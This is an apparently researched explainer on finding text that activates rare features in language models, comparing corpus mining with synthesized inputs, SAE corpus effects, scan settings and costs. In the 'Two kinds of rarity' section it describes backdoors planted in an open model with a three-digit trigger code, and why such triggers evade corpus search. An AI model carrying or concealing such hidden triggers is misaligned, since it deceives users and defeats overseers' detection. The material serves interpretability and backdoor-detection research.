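# Finding inputs that activate rare features: searching large corpora versus synthesizing text

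## What it means to look for the inputs that activate a feature

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. One of its oldest methods is to pick a single internal quantity, such as the output of one artificial neuron, and look for the inputs that make it large. If a neuron in a language model has its highest values on sentences about tides, a researcher has a first guess at what it detects. The researcher can search existing text for such sentences or construct new ones. The choice matters most when high values are rare, because a search may then find nothing, or only misleading examples.

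### Tokens, directions and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and updates it using the surrounding text. These numbers are the model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). A neuron is a unit of the network that computes one number.

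Single neurons are often poor objects of study because they can respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on image networks, shows one neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers therefore also study directions, vectors in the model's activation space that can combine many neurons. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) repeats the usual explanation for such mixed neurons, which is that a language model represents far more properties of text than its vectors have entries, so the directions for different properties overlap.

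A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find useful directions. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. From here on, we call a neuron, direction or dictionary entry a "feature" if researchers take its activation as a sign that the input has some property.

To measure how strongly a token activates a direction, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. This sum is the dot product. Take a toy model with three numbers per token and a direction for tides, v = (2, −1, 0.5). Suppose the token "tide" has the activation vector h = (1.5, 0.4, 0.8). Then

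v · h = 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.0.

For "water", with h = (0.9, 0.6, 0.2), the same sum gives 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.3.

Many SAE features have a firing threshold. In one common design, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, values above the threshold pass unchanged and values below it become zero, with a separately learned threshold for each feature. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, work with an SAE whose threshold is about 1.6. At that level "tide" fires the toy feature with an activation of 3.0, and "water" leaves it at zero. (A real SAE also adds a constant to the dot product first.)

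Some studies instead report the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is 0.75 for "tide" and 0.52 for "water". Doubling the length of h doubles the dot product but does not change the cosine, so the text with the highest cosine is not always the one that activates the feature most strongly.

### Searching and synthesizing

Suppose a real model has a tide feature. In a corpus search, also called mining, the researcher runs the model over existing text, say ten million tokens of web pages, and records the feature's activation at every token. The researcher then keeps the passages with the highest values. These top-activating examples might include a harbour timetable, a surfing forecast and a school worksheet about the moon. The corpus peak is the highest activation anywhere in the corpus, say 7. The feature's activation density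 in that corpus is the share of tokens on which it fires.

Synthesis starts from the feature. A simple program could begin with ten random tokens, replace one of them, keep the replacement if the activation rises, and repeat. After a few hundred rounds, it might produce something like "neap ebb tidal slack low tide tide", with an activation of 9. A person would probably never write that. Better versions of this token search use the model's gradients to choose the replacements. Trained generators are language models that take a direction as input and write text for it, and they can produce readable sentences. *DORA* (2022), a paper on image networks, uses the terms "data-aware" for examples from a corpus and "data-agnostic" for those from optimization.

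We can check both corpus text and synthesized text by running the model on it and reading off the feature's activation, but interpreting that activation is harder.

### From images to text

Both methods come from vision research. In the 1950s the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) begins its survey with this experiment, then turns to image classifiers, where researchers commonly looked at the nine dataset images that most activated a unit. In 2009 Erhan, Bengio and colleagues instead computed an image by starting from random pixels and adjusting them step by step to increase the activation. Without further constraints, this tends to produce unrecognizable noise that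 strongly activates the unit. Researchers spent much of the next decade on ways to keep the images natural, including blurring, small random shifts and generators trained on photographs. *Feature Visualization* arranges these methods on a scale, with unconstrained optimization at one end and plain dataset search at the other.

Applying the method to text was difficult. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler explain that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there is nothing usable between the words "green" and "red". In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) got around this by optimizing a weighted blend of words at each position and gradually shifting the weight until one word dominated. On a small model trained on image captions, the resulting five-word sequences activated neurons more strongly than the best sequences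 from the corpus.

Bäuerle and Wexler then tried the same technique on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and got unpredictable results even when they started from one of the ten best corpus sentences. In one case, "hands" was the most activating word for its position, but the procedure had already given it so little weight that it could no longer select it. In 2025, Cardoso and colleagues still describe the problem as highly prone to local minima, which are texts that no small change improves even though much better ones exist.

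### Three questions about one feature

"What activates this feature?" can mean at least three things: whether any input makes the feature fire, how high its activation can go, or what range of inputs makes it fire. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others.

One activating input proves that a feature can fire, but failing to find one in a finite search does not prove that it cannot. For example, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a generator that never fired some SAE features, but the features were not dead. A language model wrote text that fired them when the researchers gave it corpus passages to work from.

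The highest possible activation is even harder to determine. The highest activation found in a corpus is only a lower bound on it, and so is the best result of any synthesis run. In the caption model of Poerner and colleagues, the neuron for the word "race" reached 9.45 on the best corpus sequence, "finish line at a horse". An optimized sequence with misspelled words for horses and motorcycles reached 13.32, and the true maximum may be well above that. The maximum may not matter much, though, because the text that reaches it may be unlike anything the model will process in use, much as the images that most strongly activate a vision unit can be noise.

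The "race" neuron also shows that a search can understate the range of activating inputs. The corpus example suggested horse racing, and only the synthesized one included motorcycles. But synthesis is usually worse for studying range, since an optimizer searches for one extreme. *Feature Visualization* points out that a researcher with a corpus can look at the whole spectrum of activations, from barely firing to intense.

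Anyone who reads only the top of the list loses that advantage. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the nine strongest images may show just one of several kinds of input that a unit responds to, and they mention a face-detecting unit that turned out to respond to lions as well as people. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, raises the same concern about the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a well-known SAE feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is named after its strongest examples. According to the post, most of the feature's activations are on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

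Which of these questions is worth pursuing depends on how the answer will be used. Someone who wants to raise an alarm whenever a feature fires needs to know about the weak, ordinary activations just above the threshold, because those will make up most of the alarms. A single input, however strange, may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a model can be pushed into a particular internal state at all.

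### Two kinds of rarity

Some activating inputs exist in natural text but are uncommon. Suppose the tide feature also fires on Manx-language descriptions of the sea. A ten-million-token sample of English web pages may well contain no such passages. A larger sample would help, but choosing a corpus more likely to include Manx would help more.

Other inputs practically never occur in natural text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors in Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, by training small additions to its weights so that a trigger in the prompt would make it produce a fixed list of words. In 16 of the 48 backdoors, the trigger was a three-digit number in a phrase such as "authenticate with your SEP code 864". These backdoors responded to 95.3 percent of new prompts containing the right code and to 0.1 percent of prompts containing other codes. On the web, 864 is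 common in prices and page numbers but not as a SEP code, so searching another billion tokens of web pages would do little to help find the trigger.

The search finds nothing in both situations, so the searcher can't tell from an empty result whether to search more text or start synthesizing it.

A feature that practically never fires on today's text may still fire in use, since anyone who learns the code can type it. For a more ordinary kind of rarity, suppose that a feature fires on roughly one token in a billion. A corpus of ten million tokens would contain 0.01 firings on average, so a researcher would most likely see none. A service that processed 100 billion tokens a day would produce about a hundred firings daily, which is a lot if the feature marks a behaviour that its developers would want to stop.

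The text researchers search differs from the text a released model receives. Cardoso and colleagues note that the datasets researchers search are typically smaller than the model's own training data. Users of a released model also give it private documents, error logs, mixtures of languages, and prompts written to get around its safeguards. A feature's rarity therefore depends on the corpus. A feature that almost never fires on news articles may fire constantly in customer-service chats.

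### The corpus behind an SAE feature

Researchers train an SAE on a corpus, so the choice of text affects the results before any search begins. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that the SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 in Gemma Scope, a public collection, were trained on 4 billion to 16 billion tokens. Even a corpus that large is only a sample, and an SAE is unlikely to learn a dictionary entry for a concept that hardly appears in it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) treats the poor representation of such "tail concepts" as a limitation of SAEs and proposes specialized SAEs for particular domains.

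The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on a small chat model, studies the direction associated with refusing requests. SAEs trained on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features, but an SAE trained on chat data did better. These results are preliminary and cover one direction in one model, but they fit the guess that web pages contain few examples of assistants refusing requests.

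In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of the corpus by training pairs of SAEs from different random starting points and measuring what share of the features matched. For a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model with public training data, 29 percent matched when the SAEs were trained on text that Pythia had generated, compared with 13 percent when they were trained on FLAN, a set of instruction data unlike Pythia's original training text. But in four of the five models that they also tested on web text, more features matched with either web corpus than with the model's own output.

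Some of the variation comes from the random seed rather than the corpus. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30 percent of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Meta's Llama 3 8B were shared across different seeds. So when an SAE has no feature for a concept, the concept may have been too rare in the training text, or a training run with a different seed might have learned it.

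In either case, the existing dictionary has no feature for the concept, so even a perfect search over it would miss the concept. Researchers can get a direction in other ways, such as subtracting the model's average activation on one set of texts from its average on another. That avoids relying on the SAE's corpus, but the direction then depends on which texts they chose to compare.

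## Scanning a corpus for the strongest examples

The program for a corpus search is simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing its settings. A poor setting can make a working feature look dead, or make a broad feature look narrow without any obvious sign of error.

### Choosing the text

Researchers often start with text similar to the SAE's training data. Less similar text can leave many more features without examples. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) scanned ten million tokens of RedPajama, a collection of web text, for the 131,000 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15 percent of the features in a layer never fired. On the Pile, a mixed collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 percent never fired. Most of the features that never fired on RedPajama were therefore working, but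 the sample lacked the text that activates them.

Larger SAEs seem to need a corpus that more closely matches their training data. About 30 percent of the features in the 131,000-feature SAE fired at most 200 times on the RedPajama sample, compared with roughly 10 percent in a 16,000-feature SAE for the same model. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

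Setting some text aside before the scan also helps, because a description of a feature should be tested on passages that weren't used to write it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses about 500,000 tokens of articles for writing descriptions and another 500,000 from different articles for testing them. When the target is itself an activation taken from a document, the search should skip that document, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues do, because otherwise it may return the passage the target came from.

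### Cutting the text into windows

Most scans cut documents into short windows of equal length, which are easy to process in batches and to read. But an autoregressive language model computes a token's activation only from that token and the ones before it, so the first token in a window has no context. If a window begins at "bank", the activation on that token is the same whether the previous word in the document was "river" or "savings".

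Overlapping windows fix this but require more computation. De Schamphelaere and colleagues searched ten million tokens from 11,809 web documents in windows of 64 tokens. Their main text gives the stride, the distance between the starts of neighbouring windows, as 32 tokens, but their appendix gives it as 16. The appendix's count of 595,404 windows shows that 16 is correct, since a stride of 32 would give only about 312,500. A stride of 16 would give about 625,000 windows if the documents were joined into one continuous text. The shortfall of 29,600 is two or three windows per document, roughly what we would expect if windows never run from one document into the next.

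With a stride of 16, almost every token appears in four windows, and in one of them at least 48 tokens come before it. The model then processes about 38 million token positions instead of ten million.

Overlapping short windows does not help with a feature that depends on something 500 tokens earlier, which will look dead or weak in every window. When Paulo and colleagues lengthened their contexts from 256 tokens to the 1,024 used in training the SAE, the share of features that never fired fell from 15 percent to 5 percent. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, uses windows of 128 tokens for an SAE from the Gemma Scope collection whose own context size is 1,024. Some of that SAE's features may look dead or weak there only because the windows are too short.

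The passage people read can be shorter than the one the model processed. Paulo and colleagues ran the model on 256 tokens but showed 32-token excerpts to the language model that described the features, so they expected poor descriptions of long-range features. The excerpt's position also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) centres its excerpts on the activating token, with 32 tokens of surrounding text, whereas *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses that token and up to 32 tokens before it. In a centred excerpt, a reader may well base a guess about the feature on words after the token, which cannot have contributed to its activation.

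Excerpts that leave out the text that caused the feature to fire often look random. For example, the activation might peak on a comma in every excerpt, with nothing else in common between them. One can test for this by running the model on each excerpt alone and checking whether the feature still fires. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did this when they collected SAE examples to train their generator, and discarded every excerpt where the feature no longer fired.

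### Scoring tokens and keeping a list

For an SAE feature, the natural score is its activation. The pre-threshold value is worth recording because it distinguishes a feature that peaks at 1.5, just below a threshold of 1.6, from one that never gets above zero.

For a target that is itself an activation, De Schamphelaere and colleagues use a centred cosine. They subtract the corpus's average activation, μ, from both vectors before comparing them, and give each window x the score of its best token:

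s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v − μ, hₜ(x) − μ).

Suppose the average activation is μ = (10, 0), and two tokens have activations (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.98, so they seem almost the same. Centring them by subtracting μ gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Without centring, a search could return many passages that match the target only in the part that all text shares.

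The ranking should exclude some tokens. Many models expect a special token at the start of each text, and Paulo and colleagues discarded Gemma's activations at that position after learning that its SAEs had not been trained on them. If every top example peaks at the start of the window, the special token is the first thing to check.

The program then keeps a running list of the highest-scoring windows for each feature. Say the list for our tide feature holds 16 windows, and the weakest scores 4.2. The program discards a new window that scores 3.9 but replaces the weakest entry with one that scores 5.1. Storing 16 scores and window numbers for each of 131,072 features takes only about 17 megabytes, at eight bytes per pair.

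### Removing duplicates

Overlapping windows create duplicates. One occurrence of a word that strongly activates the feature can take four places on the list, so a list of 16 windows might contain only four different occurrences. De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoid this by allowing only one window per document when they select examples for a feature's description.

That rule does not catch text repeated across documents, such as a cookie notice or a news-agency story that appears on fifty websites. A list full of these can make a feature look extremely specific. Such repetition is much more common in some corpora than in others. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took passages of 16 to 64 tokens and checked whether they recurred, token for token, in a separate sample of documents from the same source. In English web text, 0.4 percent of the passages recurred, compared with 38 percent in Isabelle,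 a language for writing computer-checked proofs.

Exact matching will miss a copy with one changed date, so comparing short runs of tokens is better. De Schamphelaere and colleagues do this for a related purpose: they remove evaluation passages that share more than 5 percent of their seven-token runs with the generator's training text. A similar rule would work for a top-activating list. The program should save many more candidates than it needs, because if it saves only 16 and 12 are copies, it will have already discarded the next-best passages that could replace them.

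### Sampling below the top

Even a clean list of top examples contains only the feature's strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the top examples alone were concise and accurate for those examples but missed much of the weaker activity. Descriptions written from examples in all ten deciles of the activation range were sometimes too broad to be useful. A mixture is a reasonable compromise, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations.

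Quartiles contain equal numbers of examples, and most features fire weakly much more often than strongly. Suppose the tide feature fires on 1,000 windows, with 900 of them scoring below 3 and the highest scoring 7. If we take five at random from each quartile, about 18 of the 20 will score below 3.

The alternative is to divide the range of scores into equal parts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues do this for their test examples, taking five windows from each of four bands between zero and the feature's maximum. This gives strong activations a larger share of the sample, but it can leave the lowest band almost empty. For the tide feature, that band runs from 0 to 1.75, and only scores above about 1.6 count as firing. If a feature's maximum is below 6.4, its entire lowest band is below the threshold. De Schamphelaere and colleagues fill the gaps with more top-activating windows, which skews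 the sample back towards the strongest activations. Starting the lowest band at the threshold would avoid this.

The running list discards weaker examples, so the program has to save them separately during the scan. It can keep a random sample of all the windows that activate each feature and sort them into bands at the end. Sampling the corpus at random instead can miss a feature's strong activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that its samples of 640 tokens were too small to contain strong activations for all except the most common features.

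Random sampling also adds noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had one language model describe SAE features from examples and another score the descriptions, then repeated the procedure with new random draws from the same corpus. On three of their four scoring methods, the ten best-scoring features from two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Each of their corpora had only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, so a larger scan might give more consistent results, but it is worth trying at least a second draw before picking out individual features.

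### Published settings

Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a minimum checklist of settings that papers should report. Published scans differ so much that one is clearly needed.

| Search | Tokens searched | Tokens per window |
|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues, each of four corpora | 0.32 million | 32 |
| Neuronpedia, Llama Scope SAE for Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1 million | 128 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, OpenWebText | 3.2 million | 64 |
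| Neuronpedia, SAE for Pythia-70M, the Pile | 4.2 million | 128 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the Pile | 4.7 million | 128 |
| Paulo and colleagues, RedPajama | 10 million | 256 |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues, Ultra-FineWeb | 10 million | 64, overlapping |

The Neuronpedia totals come from multiplying the number of prompts by their length. The Gemma page, for instance, lists 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens. These settings are for individual SAEs, so other pages on the site may differ.

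Three to ten million tokens is enough to get examples for most features in a dictionary, but it is far less than the SAE's training data. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained their 131,072-feature SAE on a billion tokens, a hundred times as much text as they searched for its corpus peaks. For a separate dictionary of 2,097,152 features, they scanned a billion tokens, and every feature fired at least once. A feature's reported "maximum activation" is only the highest value found in the text searched, so it helps to know how much text that was. In the ten-million-token experiment, the average best cosine for held-out activations was still rising by about 0.025 with each doubling of the corpus.

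### What a scan costs

De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that their ten-million-token scan took 6.3 seconds per target on an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. That figure is an average over 512 targets, so the whole scan took

6.3 × 512 ≈ 3,226 seconds, or about 54 minutes.

A search for one target takes much longer than six seconds, because nearly all of the time goes into running the model, which has to process the same text whether there is one target or 512.

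Adding features to a scan takes little extra computation. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations per token, or fewer if the scan stops at the layer of interest. The activation vectors have 5,120 entries, so a dot product with one direction takes about 10,000 operations. Scoring all 131,072 features of an SAE takes about 1.3 billion operations per token, only a few percent of the computation needed to run the model.

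Scanning more text takes more GPU time. At the same speed, a billion tokens would take about 90 GPU-hours with the fourfold overlap, or about 24 without it. For very large corpora, it may be better to scan once without overlap and then rerun the most promising passages with more context.

Scanning is less efficient when a new direction turns up after the scan. Suppose a researcher has saved the top 16 passages for every SAE feature and then computes a direction for sarcasm by comparing two sets of texts. The best passage for the new direction may not be on any of the saved lists, so the model has to process the corpus again. This second scan takes the full 54 minutes for one direction, while a token search for one target took De Schamphelaere and colleagues between five and sixteen minutes.

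Cardoso and colleagues also note that a scan is efficient for thousands of directions at once but becomes prohibitive for directions found in other ways, or for larger components such as circuits. "Prohibitive" seems too strong for a single direction and a ten-million-token corpus, but about right for someone who produces a hundred directions one at a time and scans for each separately, which would take 90 hours. Waiting to scan for all hundred together would reduce that to about an hour.

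The other option is to store the activations, so that the researcher can score a new direction by computing dot products without running the model again. With 5,120 entries per token and two bytes per entry, ten million tokens take up about 102 gigabytes for one layer, or 390 gigabytes if we keep every copy from the overlapping windows. A billion tokens would need about ten terabytes per layer without the extra copies. Storing only the SAE features that fire, about 64 per token, takes much less space, but those values cannot give exact scores for a new direction because the SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the activation. Fine-tuning the model changes its activations, so the researcher would have to compute and store them again.

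### Searching a specialist corpus

If a feature responds to something uncommon, much of a general scan covers irrelevant text. Targeted mining tries to avoid this by collecting text on a likely topic before running the model. Suppose a feature activates on one in a million windows of general web text, but on one in a thousand windows from physics papers. A scan of physics papers then needs a thousandth as much text to find the same number of examples.

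In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith describe a practical method for finding such text, which they developed to train specialized SAEs. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a query to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. In another experiment, they used five short biographies to retrieve eight million tokens from the Pile.

They compared several ways to retrieve the text. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. Dense retrieval uses a separate neural network to turn each text into a vector, then picks the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to those of the examples. It can find relevant documents that use different words from the examples. The researchers then reranked the retrieved documents by how closely their effect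 on the SAE's weights in training would match that of the examples.

Dense retrieval beat BM25 for training the physics SAE, and the BM25 version did especially badly on physics questions and answers, which have a different format from research papers. Reranking added a small further improvement. Muhamed and colleagues measured success by how well the language model predicted text when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's own activations. They did not test whether the retrieved text contained higher activations for a given feature than a random sample of the same size. It probably did for features about physics, but their experiments do not show how much higher.

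Targeted mining also requires guessing the topic, which is often what the researcher wants to learn. A weak example from a general scan can suggest one. If the best passage for an unknown feature mentions tides and scores just above the threshold, the researcher can retrieve a few million tokens about the sea and scan those. Synthesized text can also be a starting point.

This works less well for features that respond to form. A feature that fires on the third column of a table, or on a word's second appearance in a paragraph, has no obvious topic to search for. A search for tables might help with the first, but only after someone has guessed that the feature responds to tables.

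A partly right guess about what a feature responds to can be more misleading than a wrong one, which may turn up nothing. If the researcher scans only physics text, all the top examples will be about physics, even if the feature responds to equations in any subject. Scanning the same amount of general text helps check for this. If economics papers produce similar activations, the physics explanation is too narrow. The researcher also needs the general scan to make any claim about how often the feature fires, because it will usually fire much more often in text chosen to activate it.

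## How a feature's apparent meaning changes with the corpus

Large collections of ordinary text can mislead researchers about what a feature means, just as a corpus of only physics papers can, because each contains only some of the kinds of text that activate the feature. A researcher using only physics papers at least knows that the corpus is narrow. The best-known demonstration with ordinary text comes from BERT.

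### One neuron, three descriptions

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base without training it further. The sentences came from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 items from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

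BERT puts a classification token at the start of every input, and researchers often use that token's final-layer vector as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues also did this, representing each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the vector as a neuron and ranked the sentences by their values at that position.

On the Quora questions, neuron 221 looked like a detector for song titles. Its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, the top sentences were about characters taking out objects, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each corpus on its own suggests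 a clear description of the neuron, but the three descriptions have nothing obvious in common.

To find out how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, such as a shared topic, phrase or length. Some sets were the ten sentences from one corpus that most activated a neuron. Others were the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random. Two people judged each set. They knew which corpus it came from, but not whether the sentences were random.

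| Set of ten sentences | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Readers disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The two readers rarely saw the same pattern in a random set, so the patterns in the top-activating sets were mostly real. Those patterns also changed with the corpus. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

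That average probably comes from very few neurons. The researchers say they annotated 25, but their counts for the separate corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25, which suggests that they annotated 25 lists of sentences, perhaps from only about seven different neurons. They also give no figure for two samples from the same corpus, so some of the 2.5 patterns might have appeared without any change of corpus.

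### How one direction can pick unrelated sentences

A toy model with two numbers per sentence shows how this can happen. Let v = (1, 0) be a neuron, whose activation is the sentence's first number, and let w = (0.6, 0.8) be a random direction. We search two small corpora, one of questions and one of sentences from novels.

| Sentence | Corpus | Vector h | v · h | w · h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does this song mean? | Questions | (3.0, 4.0) | 3.0 | 5.0 |
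| Who wrote this song? | Questions | (2.8, 3.9) | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| How do I boil rice? | Questions | (1.0, 4.5) | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| How do I solve this equation? | Questions | (−1.0, 4.2) | −1.0 | 2.8 |
| She pulled a letter from her bag. | Novels | (2.9, −4.0) | 2.9 | −1.5 |
| He took a key from his pocket. | Novels | (2.7, −4.2) | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| The rain had stopped by morning. | Novels | (0.5, −4.0) | 0.5 | −2.9 |
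| "Good evening," he said. | Novels | (−1.2, −4.5) | −1.2 | −4.3 |

The neuron's top two questions are about songs, with activations of 3.0 and 2.8. Its top two sentences from novels are about taking things out of bags and pockets, with activations of 2.9 and 2.7. The activations are almost equal, but the vectors are far apart. The question about a song's meaning is at a distance of 8.0 from the sentence about the letter, and 4.0 from the question about the equation.

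Each list has a theme because similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences most like the first one are likely to come next. This is also true of the random direction w. Its lists contain the same songs and the same bags and pockets, though with very different scores.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found signs of the same geometry in BERT. A simple linear classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which corpus it came from, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions. To test the effect of neighbours, they compared the similarities among a direction's top ten sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the corpus. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 for top-ten lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one, where 1 means the distributions are identical.

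They conclude that the patterns come mainly from sentences being close together. Since the overlap was low in both groups, it seems safer to say only that closeness contributes. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for all the corpora combined (p = 0.0004), but not for either Wikipedia corpus alone.

Differences between the six readers were another source of error. The average number of patterns each reader found per list ranged from 0.56 to 1.6.

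Unusual sentences also caused some of the repetition. The one percent of Quora questions furthest from all the others filled 48 percent of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric filled 56 places. Anyone scanning for many features at once can check for this problem by counting how often each passage appears across the lists. Unusual sentences were not the whole explanation, though, because the patterns still changed between corpora after the researchers removed the most distant ten percent.

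### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could represent a concept. A global concept has a direction along which sentences with the concept become steadily more common, whatever the starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region occupied by one corpus. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no such direction.

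In the toy model, songs are a local concept if they appear only in the cluster at the right-hand edge. They would be a dataset-level concept if they became steadily more common from left to right among the questions but not the novels, and a global concept if they did so in both.

A top-ten list can't distinguish between these, since all three can put songs at the top. The researchers therefore looked at the whole range of activations. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. On the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Five counts in random order would strictly rise or strictly fall only 2/5! = 1.7 percent of the time.

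They ran this test on every neuron with 915 words that appeared at least 100 times in each corpus.

| Corpora in which the word shows a steady trend | Share of neuron–word pairs |
|---|---|
| One given corpus | 23–30% |
| Both of two given corpora | 7–11% |
| All of three given corpora | 3–4% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Most trends found in one corpus did not repeat in another. In the novels, 27.0 percent of the pairs had a trend, but only 5.9 percent of the pairs had the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, so about a fifth of the trends in the novels repeated. Even between the two Wikipedia corpora, fewer than half of the trends in the smaller one repeated in the larger.

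Some of these failures are probably noise. A word that appears 100 times has about 20 appearances per group, so chance can easily put one group out of order and hide a real trend. The test may therefore make BERT's concepts look more specific to one corpus than they are.

Some directions seem to be global. About 1.6 percent of the pairs had a trend in the same direction in all four corpora, compared with the roughly 0.06 percent we would expect if the trends in different corpora were unrelated. The words with the most consistent trends were mainly quotation marks, common verbs such as "can" and "is", and other grammatical words. The global concepts in this layer may therefore concern grammar and style more than topics, but trends are also easier to detect for frequent words because they have larger counts.

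### How far the BERT result reaches

The experiment covers only one layer of a 2018 model and one vector per sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the same thing happens there, but they did not test this fully or look at the vectors for individual words.

The result for random directions is a bigger limitation. It extends the warning to any direction someone might compute, but it also weakens the claim that the neuron's meaning changes, because a random direction has no meaning to change and the neurons in this layer may not have one either. If they don't, the experiment shows that people can find themes in lists for meaningless directions, and we can conclude little from it about a feature that does have a clear meaning.

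*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this reading. The researchers optimized an input vector for each of 924 BERT neurons without requiring it to match a real word. On average, these vectors activated their neurons over 30 times as strongly as the best single word in the vocabulary. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was only 0.12. The researchers conclude that single neurons do not generally represent words. But the optimized vectors are unlike anything BERT receives as text, so they are weak evidence about how the neurons respond to real sentences.

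Neurons with a narrower function may be more consistent. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that each promote one particular next token are more likely to behave the same way in different contexts. In each case, the most activating prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile. This is some evidence of consistency, but searching each part separately would be a stronger test.

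### Do SAE features keep their meaning?

There are reasons to expect SAE features to do better than BERT's neurons. Researchers train SAEs so that only a few features are active at once, which should make each one more specific. Many SAE features also have a firing threshold, so searching a corpus with no relevant text can return an empty list, whereas the same search for a neuron without a threshold always returns a top ten.

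Few studies directly test whether a feature's apparent meaning changes with the corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues come closest. They also ran their describe-and-score procedure for the same SAE features separately on the Pile, C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. A feature with a stable meaning should receive similar scores on each corpus unless its topic is missing from some of them.

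The scores did not agree well across corpora. Their intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features, ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, depending on the model and the scoring method. A value of 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 is poor.

This looks like the BERT result, but repeated draws from a single corpus agreed no better, with values from −0.08 to 0.35. Agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, where differences in subject matter can't explain much. So much of the disagreement is probably sampling noise, and we can't tell from this study how much the change of corpus adds to it.

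The scores also measure how well a description predicts activations, not what it says. The descriptions remained similar across all the conditions tested, according to two automatic measures of text similarity. This is mild evidence that the features kept their meanings, although such measures often give high values to any two short descriptions in the same style.

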